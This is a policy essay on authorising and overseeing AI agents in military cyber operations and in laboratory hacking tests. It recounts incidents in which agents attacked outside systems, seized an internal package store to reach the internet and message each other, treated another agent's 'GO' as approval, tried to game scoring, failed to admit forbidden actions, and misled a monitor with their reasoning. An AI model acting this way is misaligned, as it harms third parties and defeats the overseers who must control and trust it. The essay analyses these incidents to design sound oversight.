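Agents sometimes try to get around access barriers. In an OpenAI test of office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. An ordinary company can tell its agent to respect every barrier, but an agent on an offensive operation has permission to defeat some of them. The authorisation must therefore separate the target's defences, which the agent may try to defeat, from the agency's own filters and monitors, which it must leave alone even though both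 may produce the same error message.

### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command has said more than most military organisations about how it limits its agents. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 by building agents for a few jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. The agents trained and worked in an isolated environment before the command let them onto the Army's part of the Defense Department network.

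Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander, said in October that the command treats each agent like a new human operator. "They're only allowed to do so much," The Vanguard USA quoted him as saying. People check an agent's work and retrain it if necessary before moving on to the next task. The command intends to loosen the limits in steps as the agents prove reliable. Eubank said that none had yet strayed.

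Loosening an agent's limits gradually, as with a new recruit, is sensible, but the command should retest the agent under the original limits each time it replaces the underlying model. A sergeant who has been reliable for two years will probably be reliable next month, but after a model change, an agent's record reflects the old model's behavior and may not predict the new one's. Good work on the Army's own network is also weak evidence that an agent will behave well on a foreign one, where most of the machines belong to strangers.

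Eubank's statement that all the work has a human in the loop could also mean several things. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the phrase covers weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected, including some "fire and forget" missiles. By that definition, an agent that chose every step of an attack on a server would have a human in the loop if a person had picked the server. Eubank seems to mean something stricter, since he describes people checking the agents' work, though only once a day.

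The Army is also preparing a standing authorisation for defence. Under Project Griffin, agents would respond to intruders on Army networks within limits set by human operators. MeriTalk reported that the Army received more than 100 submissions and was due to make its first two awards in October, for the part of the system that takes action. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, said that its existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%. That figure doesn't show how often the platform mistakes a soldier for an intruder, which will matter more once software can disconnect people in response to an alert.

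The Army has not settled which responses the agents may carry out alone. Eubank said the question was whether people were ready to let an agent take action.

### Directive 3000.09 and the June memorandum

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". When the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023, an official said that the exclusion probably dated from the original 2012 version and that the update hadn't changed it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion was still there in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

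On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the secretary of defense 90 days (until 3 September) to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written after the memorandum, describes the update as pending. An officer who wants to rely on the exclusion should check the current text first.

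The memorandum is mainly meant to get national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, it replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance, and ordered new governance policies within 90 days. It also calls for AI systems to be reliable, steerable and controllable. Nothing in Edwards's account suggests that it gives anyone a new right to approve a cyber operation.

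CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the updated directive did this but still excluded cyber capabilities, it would cover software that chose a power station for a bomber to hit, but possibly not an agent that shut down the same power station.

There is a reasonable case for some exclusion. Most military cyber agents will probably collect information or defend the Pentagon's own networks, and putting them all through a process designed for weapons would waste a lot of senior officers' time. But an agent that can cause physical damage should have to meet the same standard of human judgement as a missile. The Pentagon could achieve this by limiting the exclusion to agents that lack the access to cause such damage.

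### Do agents stay in scope?

Wang and colleagues designed ExploitGym to measure how well agents attack, but their results also show how often agents attack by some means other than the flaw they were assigned. Each of the 898 tasks gives an agent a real, known software flaw and two hours to turn it into a working attack. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a secret code, called a flag, that it can't reach by legitimate means. An AI judge then reads the record to check whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

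| Model | Flags captured | Using the assigned flaw | Using another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 (31%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 (43%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 (17%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 (58%) |

The LessWrong post *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...* quotes the published instructions, which told agents that using an unrelated flaw wouldn't count. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually come across a more useful one close to the one assigned. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for something else.

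These agents were still attacking the right target, so the experiment is evidence about which methods agents use, not about whether they affect bystanders. But methods can matter in a real operation. An agency may have approved the use of one flaw because revealing it would do little harm, and an agent that switches to another could expose one that an allied service depends on.

The researchers tested the models with safeguards off and gave them only one attempt at each task. The figure for Mythos Preview may also be slightly too favourable. A single AI judge graded Anthropic's runs. When the researchers compared that judge with human experts on 58 attempts, it made two mistakes, both times crediting an agent with using the assigned flaw when the agent had used another.

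After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test whether models would attack infrastructure outside their task. Some did when given the brief, general instructions that OpenAI gives research models. Using the instructions and operating software from OpenAI's commercial coding product instead could reduce the rate of these attacks by more than 99%.

That is a very large improvement, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and to the set-up for Codex, its coding product, in another. The test also changed both the instructions and the software, so it can't show which made the difference.

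In a later test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt on the planted service in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and solved the real task in 1.3% of runs.

Astra behaved worse in AISI's simulated challenges, where internet access appeared to be on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. It took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

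Clearer wording cut the rate about thirtyfold, which is the best published evidence for writing an authorisation carefully. The result also suggests that Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test depended partly on the particular temptation in that test. Astra's reasoning mentioned scope in every run that AISI sampled, yet the model still often went beyond it. But the reasoning also often said the environment might be simulated, so Astra might behave better on a real network. AISI is still investigating this.

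Agents' reports of their own actions are also unreliable. Axios reports that in another set of AISI's cyber tests, every model tried at least once to take an action that was out of scope or expressly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit it. An agency should therefore take its record of what happened from the network and check the agent's report against it.

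An agency can't rely on a commercial model's safeguards to keep an operation within bounds, because they can block the operation itself. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's ordinary safety filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an attack in any run. A lawful operation needs a model without those filters, which is how the researchers ran most of their tests. The agency can still use instructions and controls to keep an agent within its scope, but it should test them on the exact model it plans to use.

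Even the better of AISI's two results, 2 in 500, would not be good enough without another safeguard. At that rate, an agency that ran 1,000 operations would expect the agent to attack something outside its scope in about four of them. A filter on the agency's own network that allows connections only to the approved addresses would stop most of those attacks, provided the agent can't change the filter.

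## Who may start, stop and restart a test of offensive capability

To measure how well a model can break into computers, an AI laboratory has to let it try. A commercial model's filters block most attacks, so laboratories switch some filters off for these tests. OpenAI (2026) says it does this to estimate a model's maximum hacking ability. The company needs that estimate before release because someone who stole the model or got around its filters could use all of that ability.

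With the filters off, the laboratory relies heavily on the barriers around the test. Before the test begins, someone has to approve letting the model attack the chosen targets and decide how to isolate it, including whether it can use the internet. If there is a warning during the test, someone has to decide whether to stop. After any stop, someone has to decide when it is safe to restart. The incidents of summer 2026 came mostly from mistakes about isolation, warnings and restarts.

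### How OpenAI kept a test running

In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store that was connected to the internet. During training in May, agents had already discovered that they could use this store as a message board and to reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent doing this in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

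On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning is a normal part of a hacking test, so the alert may have looked harmless. But the agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

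The agents kept those rights until their own activity crashed the store late on 4 July. Until that outage, the testing had continued without interruption for eight days after staff first looked into it. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over the next day or so they blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store.

Testing resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were back on the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI approved the restart but doesn't identify who approved it. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which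 ran for several days.

The restart was a worse decision than the one on 27 June. The on-call staff had an alert they could reasonably misread, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. OpenAI had blocked the agents' route without understanding why they had looked for one. A cautious approver would have asked for an explanation of the agents' behaviour first, or at least restarted with only a few dozen agents and someone watching them.

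Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Wijk and colleagues. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

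Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended them. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its agents with an attack on Hugging Face, so the shutdown seems to have been luck. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on the 13th and announced the intrusion on the 16th. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

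A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate again, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It notified Hugging Face the same day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. The right to stop a test is much less useful if nobody has a complete list of what is running.

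### An agent's "GO"

Some of the agents recognised that they probably had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, and others declined to take part. Another paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems. A different agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. According to OpenAI, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

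The agent that wrote "GO" had no right to approve anything. OpenAI's staff couldn't approve the attack either, because only Hugging Face could consent to an attack on its systems. But the agents on the message board had come to look like an organisation, assigning work, asking each other to wait and vetoing proposals. A veto stopped one agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and proceeded.

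By 13 July some agents were signing their messages cryptographically because others had impersonated them, but a signature didn't give them the right to issue instructions. An agent under test should therefore treat messages from other agents as information, and accept approval only from people named in the test's instructions.

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and another could see no way to do it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack took part in it. The laboratory could easily give agents a simple way to stop and call a person, but it could not rely on them to use it.

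### Thirty minutes to rule out a real emergency

OpenAI is writing rules that sort warnings by severity and specify a response for each level. It also plans to settle who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. The published plan lists these decisions but doesn't name an office for any of them. OpenAI should assign each one before the next incident, or two managers may each assume that the other is in charge.

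Under OpenAI's most specific change, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour about severe alerts, such as one for an agent breaching a critical security boundary. Staff can end the experiment immediately. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

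The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. If the alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was false to keep the run going, and they could not have found any because the alert was real.

An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 11 July, agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, and within 26 minutes, by 05:04, they had posted working credentials to their message board. Paging staff can also take time, since OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have left plenty of time to respond. But if the first alert comes when an agent is already inside someone else's system, the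 software should stop the agent at once, and people can investigate afterwards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software the company has introduced to watch for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Anthropic, AISI and Irregular

Anthropic made that change after finding incidents of its own. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular had built simulated networks in which Anthropic's models had to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the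 two companies had left it on.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

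Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The first review had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company checks fictional names against real ones but missed this match because the real domain was not well known. Meta reportedly had a similar case in a test with Irregular, according to the AI Incident Database.

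AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access so its agents could download tools. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in its July test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

| Organisation | What it had authorised | What happened | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
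| OpenAI | Attacks on test software, without direct internet access | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days from the first intrusion until OpenAI made the connection |
| Anthropic | Attacks on simulated networks that it believed were offline | Models broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic, when it reviewed old records | Up to about seven months |
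| AISI | Attacks on a simulated network, with internet access for tools | 19 actions against real people or organisations | AISI's security team | Three days |
| Irregular | Simulated attacks for AI companies, with internet access left on by mistake | Models attacked a real website with the fictional target's name | Anthropic, its customer | Not stated |

A laboratory can't rely on victims to notice an intrusion and report it. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed theirs. An agent that breaks in through a weak password may look much like any other visitor, so the laboratory has to monitor the test from its own end.

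In all of these cases, some agents couldn't complete their tasks or believed they couldn't. OpenAI's agents had impossible problems, several of Anthropic's models couldn't reach the intended target, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Whoever approves a test should therefore ask for proof that the task is solvable. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to check this and to verify the isolation before every test. It also wants instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of statements that there is no access, because those statements may be wrong.

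Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it has since partly changed its mind. It later found that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The research model may also have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

Mythos 5's reasoning misled even one of Anthropic's new monitors into treating the environment as simulated, so that monitor would have missed the incident. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning therefore needs to be paired with one that checks network activity without using the agent's explanation.

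Irregular says the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. A critic quoted by The Record objected that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. Which tests to stop depends on where the fault was. If it was in one scenario, disabling that scenario might be enough, but if it was in the internet settings, every test with the same settings should stop until someone has checked them.

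When an outside firm runs the tests, both the laboratory and the firm should be able to stop them, and whichever does so should tell the other immediately. Anthropic stopped its tests on a Thursday and, by its own account, notified Irregular of the incidents the following Monday. Four days is a long delay when the firm may be running similar tests for other customers.

### Who is liable for an unintended intrusion?

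Hacking laws generally punish people who gain access intentionally. Under the CFAA, even the offences that cover reckless or accidental damage require intentional access without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. None of the four organisations appears to have wanted its agents to enter a third party's system, so a prosecutor would probably struggle to convict any of the four.

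If a court treats an agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the agent's remark that an attack was "arguably unauthorized" doesn't automatically count as the company's knowledge. That changes once an employee has read the remark. An employee who then lets the run continue is much closer to intending the intrusion, which is another reason to give that employee the power to stop the run.

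A company's knowledge is harder to establish when it is spread among staff. At OpenAI, one team saw unauthorised internet access in May and responders learned of the message board in June, but the leaders of the July response were unaware of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to establish criminal intent this way.

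A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but it generally has to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable laboratory would have, and caused it a loss. OpenAI could argue that its agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that other people had left the Hugging Face credentials in public. Hugging Face could reply that by 5 July OpenAI knew its agents could take over its systems and were likely to try. The restart two days later would probably be the hardest decision for OpenAI to defend.

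The internet connection was open, so AISI and Irregular could not blame an unknown flaw. It might still be hard to divide responsibility between the tester and the model's developer. In response to AISI's disclosure, Anthropic pointed out that the instructions set no specific restrictions on internet use, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. AISI could answer that a well-trained model shouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers. The contract for a test should say who pays if an agent gets out.

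Even a victim with a good case may not recover much, because courts in the United States and Britain often limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that spent a week checking and rebuilding its servers might have to pay much of the cost itself.

Fear of liability shouldn't stop a laboratory from improving its rules. US federal courts generally don't admit safety measures taken after an incident as evidence of earlier negligence, so a victim couldn't normally use the 30-minute rule to show that OpenAI had been negligent before adopting it.

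### Should many people be able to stop a test?

As with a live operation, it makes sense to let more people stop a test than start one. A mistaken stop mostly wastes the laboratory's time and money, while a mistaken decision to continue can harm people who never agreed to take part.

The main objection is the number of false alarms. A hacking test is full of activity that would be alarming anywhere else, and Irregular says existing monitors flag most of its models' legitimate actions. Real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If a much better monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless simulations, a test with 10,000 simulations would give staff about 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one real one.

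If each false alarm halted the whole test for 30 minutes, the test would lose 50 hours, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a test. Halting only the run that caused the alarm would let 99% of the runs continue, so it makes sense to let any analyst stop a single run on suspicion.

Stopping one run isn't enough when agents are in contact. At OpenAI, the other agents would still have had everything the stopped agent had posted on the message board. An analyst should be able to stop the whole test after finding evidence that an agent has left it, or that agents that should be separate are communicating. The responders on 27 June had that evidence.

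Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Staff may hesitate to stop a test if a manager complained about the previous stop. The laboratory should record false alarms as faults in the monitor and never penalise someone for stopping a test in good faith.

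Better monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's newest system uses roughly 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This expense is easier to justify for a test of hacking ability than for most other work, because the laboratory has deliberately removed other protections.

A more serious objection is that stopping tests can reduce safety, because a laboratory that never finishes measuring what a model can do may release it with too little protection. This is a good reason to keep stops short and to fix unreliable monitors. But the laboratory can delay the release until it has finished the test, so the objection is a weak reason to make stopping difficult.

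Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. On 20 July OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Whoever stops a test should first cut the test's network connections and save its records, then arrange for someone to find whatever the agents left behind, including on other people's systems.

### Why fewer people should restart it

A restart is rarely as urgent as a stop, so the laboratory can restrict the decision to a few people and give them time to investigate. Before restarting, they should be able to explain what went wrong, why the agents did it and why it is unlikely to happen again. An analyst may know enough to stop a run without being able to explain any of this.

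A small group of approvers can still decide badly if it lacks information. The leaders of OpenAI's July response had the authority to handle the incident but didn't have the warning from May. A request to restart a test should include every earlier alert about the same model, test or shared system, and someone should be assigned to find them. If the approvers can't get that information, the test should stay off.

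Senior staff may also be the people who most want to restart, because a delayed test can delay a release. It would be sensible to require one signature from the team running the test and another from a security officer who isn't judged on meeting the release date. Both signatories should have deputies so that one person's holiday doesn't delay the restart. If the test has intruded into another organisation's systems, someone more senior should approve the restart. At OpenAI, the board-level Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face incident, could take that decision.

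Approvers also need a standard to apply. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that OpenAI ended an earlier pause without a properly formalised standard. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused internal use of a model that got around its isolation, then restored access weeks later with new monitoring. It had replayed a small set of the earlier cases and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It judged everything they missed low in severity.

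That criticism is fair even if the decision was right. Replaying known cases is a useful check, but it can't show how the model will behave when it finds a new way out. People who choose the standard after seeing the results may choose one that the model passes. The laboratory should write down its conditions for restarting before a test begins, and add to them if the incident reveals something unexpected.

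Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Many other projects were to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that, according to the company, the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also concluded that its Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own rules required a pause.

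Anthropic offers a good example of restarting in stages. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them, and each needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. After the July incidents, Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk tasks paused until someone could review each one.

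A hacking test could restart in the same way, beginning with a few agents on tasks that someone has confirmed are solvable. The laboratory could add more agents if, after a day, a person checks the records and finds nothing that the monitors missed. This would have delayed OpenAI's July test slightly, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart, so even a brief, closely supervised trial might have caught the problem three days before they reached Hugging Face.

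## How approvals are recorded and checked by outsiders

People who request and approve operations together every week are unlikely to find much wrong with each other's decisions, so someone outside the organisation should check those decisions. Offensive operations are usually secret, and the target's owner may never notice the intrusion, so the reviewer depends heavily on the written record.

That record may not be good enough. CJME reported that Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) once could not assess whether the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, had followed the rules because the ministry's records were so poor. The case didn't involve hacking, but an agency that runs an agent overnight could easily have the same problem.

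### What the record should contain

Suppose a government agency has sent an agent into the server that holds the manufacturer's stolen records. A reviewer would need the following:

| Part | Example | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The operations package, with any earlier drafts | See whether the team split the operation or lowered its estimates |
| What the approver knew | Who rented the server, how sure the analysts were, and any objections | Judge the decision without hindsight |
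| Reasons | Why asking the hosting company would not have worked | Tell a considered decision from a signature |
| Scope | One address and two folders, until 6 a.m. on Friday | Compare the approval with the log |
| Conditions | An officer confirms that day who rents the server | Check that the officer did so |
| The agent's log | Every command, with its time and target | Reconstruct the operation |
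| Result | Records copied; a dentist's website offline for four minutes | Compare the expected harm with the actual harm |
| Departures from scope | The agent opened a third folder | Find out who noticed, when, and what they did |

What the approver knew is the easiest part of the record to lose, because much of it comes from conversations. When the approver signs, the agency should save a copy of the file and add a note of any spoken briefing.

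Canada's rules for collecting intelligence are a good model for recording and checking approvals. The minister must give the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, everything the minister had when deciding, except Cabinet secrets. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2025), the file for one cybersecurity authorisation included the application, a letter from the organisation that wanted protection, six threat assessments and a report on the year's outcomes. It also held the briefing note, the slides and the answers to the commissioner's earlier remarks. Nobody has to send the commissioner such a file for an offensive operation.

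The reasons recorded for an approval should address the particular case. In 2025 Canada's Intelligence Commissioner refused to approve a new class of otherwise illegal acts by the country's domestic security service, partly because the minister hadn't explained how the acts would stay within the law's limits. Repeating the statute's wording was not enough, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

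Besides the network's record of what the agent did, the log should include the model's version, its instructions and any actions the control software blocked. To make tampering visible, the software can attach to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Altering an old entry then changes every code after it. The agency should regularly send the latest code to someone outside, because a person who controls the log could otherwise recalculate all the codes.

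### Notice to the US Congress

Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. The committees receive the notice too late to stop the operation, but they can question the Secretary and change the law. The Secretary writes the procedures for these notices, and the section doesn't specify what a notice must contain. If someone leaks a sensitive operation, the Secretary must try to ensure that the committees hear about the leak immediately.

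The section doesn't apply to covert action, which has its own reporting rules, or to a training exercise if every country where the exercise is meant to have effects has consented.

The definition of a sensitive operation leaves out other cases too. The military could probably disable an ordinary criminal group's server without notifying Congress, because the group is neither a country nor a foreign terrorist organisation. The Secretary's power to add operations doesn't change that. The department also rates the risk of its own operations, so a team that underestimates the risk may avoid both higher-level approval and a notice to Congress, unless officials later find that the collateral effects were medium or high.

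It is also unclear when the 48 hours begin if an operation lasts for months, as Glowing Symphony did against the Islamic State. The sensible reading is that the Secretary should report each major strike. Otherwise, the committees might hear nothing until the campaign ends.

A quarterly briefing fills some of these gaps. Section 394 requires the Secretary to brief the same committees on any military cyber operations in the previous quarter, including clandestine ones, according to the U.S. Code. The briefing would cover the operation on the criminal group's server, but the committees might not hear about an operation in early January until April. Neither duty covers the August 2026 programme for companies, which reports only within the executive branch.

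Section 396 separately requires the Secretary to tell the committees within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, and to summarise the legal reviews of such capabilities every quarter. This works well for a tool that lawyers can examine in advance, but is harder to apply to an agent that writes new attack code during an operation, because nobody will have reviewed that code.

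Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of some preparatory operations, such as those before a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in 2021, so the argument may need updating. It is still a useful warning, because breaking into a power grid to prepare for a later attack already creates much of the diplomatic risk.

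Congress can't judge whether an operation followed the approval rules without seeing them. In 2018, Memorandum 13 changed how the President delegates cyber operations. The administration then took more than 17 months to provide the documents Congress needed for oversight, according to Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties had asked the President for the documents in a letter, MeriTalk reported. When the letter didn't work, Congress put a demand for the memorandum into the annual defence act.

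Langevin said that reading the memorandum made him more confident that the necessary checks were in place, which suggests that the administration gained little by keeping it secret. The same act required a report on all "named" military cyber operations from the previous calendar year, which would presumably exclude unnamed ones.

### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office approves equipment interference warrants and later inspects how the agencies used their powers. It reviews ministers' section 7 approvals only afterwards.

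A decision by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (2019) about MI5, the domestic security service, shows how much both kinds of check rely on what an agency discloses. MI5 had told the Commissioner that it had inadequate control over where it stored data in one of its computer systems. Files could reach shared drives automatically, or an analyst could put them there. The Commissioner had no doubt that MI5 had held and handled data unlawfully, objected to its phrase "compliance difficulties" as a euphemism, and called the scale and duration of the problem "entirely unheralded".

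A judge who approves a warrant has to assume that the agency will handle the results as promised. If it doesn't, even a careful decision about whether to break into a computer protects the people whose data is on it less than it seems to. Autonomous agents make mishandling more likely because they copy files into working folders and may pass them to other agents. An inspector should therefore choose a few stolen files and trace every copy, instead of only reading the agency's deletion policy.

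### Canada's two reviews

Of the three countries, Canada has published the most detailed outside reviews of offensive cyber operations. Its review agency, NSIRA, first examined how CSE, the signals intelligence agency, planned and approved the operations, and then examined the operations themselves.

NSIRA's *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* covers the period up to August 2020, when the first ministerial authorisations ended. NSIRA praised CSE for building a comprehensive system and involving Global Affairs Canada early, but found that CSE's applications didn't give ministers enough detail to understand what they were approving. The classes of activity were so general that one could cover almost anything done in cyberspace, and the usual description of a target was "foreign actor". The applications gave more specific techniques and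 examples, but the authorisations, which were the only binding documents, left them out.

NSIRA also found that an operational document approved by lower-level managers sometimes contained important information missing from the plans their seniors had approved. When Global Affairs Canada concluded that operations complied with international law, it didn't explain why.

CSE's published response of the same title gives the government's replies:

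| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Define activities, techniques and targets more precisely | Agreed, but CSE said the minister always had enough detail |
| Assess all relevant foreign policy risks | Agreed |
| Consult other departments on wider priorities | Agreed in principle |
| Set a threshold between active operations and pre-emptive defensive ones | Rejected |
| Tell the minister that CSE may collect information during an operation under a separate authorisation | Agreed |
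| Put all relevant information in every operational plan and share it with Global Affairs Canada | Rejected |
| Give operators structured training on their legal limits | Agreed |
| Set out the applicable international law, and document a legal assessment of each operation | Partly agreed |
| Share new information about risks, including during an operation | Agreed |

The rejected threshold matters because only an active operation needs the foreign minister's consent. CSE replied that it does not conduct pre-emptive defensive operations and that the law does not provide for them. That reply is hard to reconcile with CSE's briefing material, reproduced in the review, which says defensive operations can start in response to a threat or "proactively to prevent a cyber threat". CSE may have meant that it always has evidence of a credible threat first, in which case it could have made that the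 written threshold.

NSIRA's later *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations* used four case studies and found that the operations were lawful. NSIRA also inspected technical elements of one operation to verify parts of it independently. But its *2022 Annual Report* describes "significant challenges" in getting access to CSE's information. NSIRA could not be confident that what it received was complete, which makes its finding that the operations were lawful less reassuring.

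CSE agreed, at least in principle, with five of the seven recommendations, including consulting government lawyers at every stage and asking the police and the security service whether they could achieve the same objective. It rejected a recommendation that Global Affairs Canada be able to assess technical risks independently, arguing that CSE relies on the ministry for foreign policy and the ministry relies on CSE for technology. This division of work is efficient, but it means that only the people who want the operation assess whether the technique could go wrong.

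The most important disagreement was over whether ministers should receive a separate application for each operation. NSIRA wanted separate applications so that ministers could judge whether each operation was proportionate. CSE wanted to keep basing applications on broad objectives, because it may not know a target's identity or location when it applies.

CSE has a fair point about speed, but broad authorisations are riskier when an agent is involved, because neither the minister nor the operator may have chosen the target. A reasonable compromise would be to keep broad authorisations for low-risk operations and require a separate application for any operation above a set threshold, such as one that could affect a hospital.

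When an operation involves two agencies, the one answerable for it might be unable to check whether it was lawful if the other doesn't share its plans and risk assessments. NSIRA found that CSE didn't routinely share these with the security service when working under that service's legal authority, according to CSE's *Responses to finding and recommendations*. CSE agreed to share them.

Outside review also needs staff. CSE answered 454 questions for 26 external reviews in the year to March 2026, and took part in an NSIRA pilot that examined CSE's technical systems directly. Yet NSIRA's secretariat expects to lose about 12 full-time posts to spending cuts by 2028–29, according to the Government of Canada.

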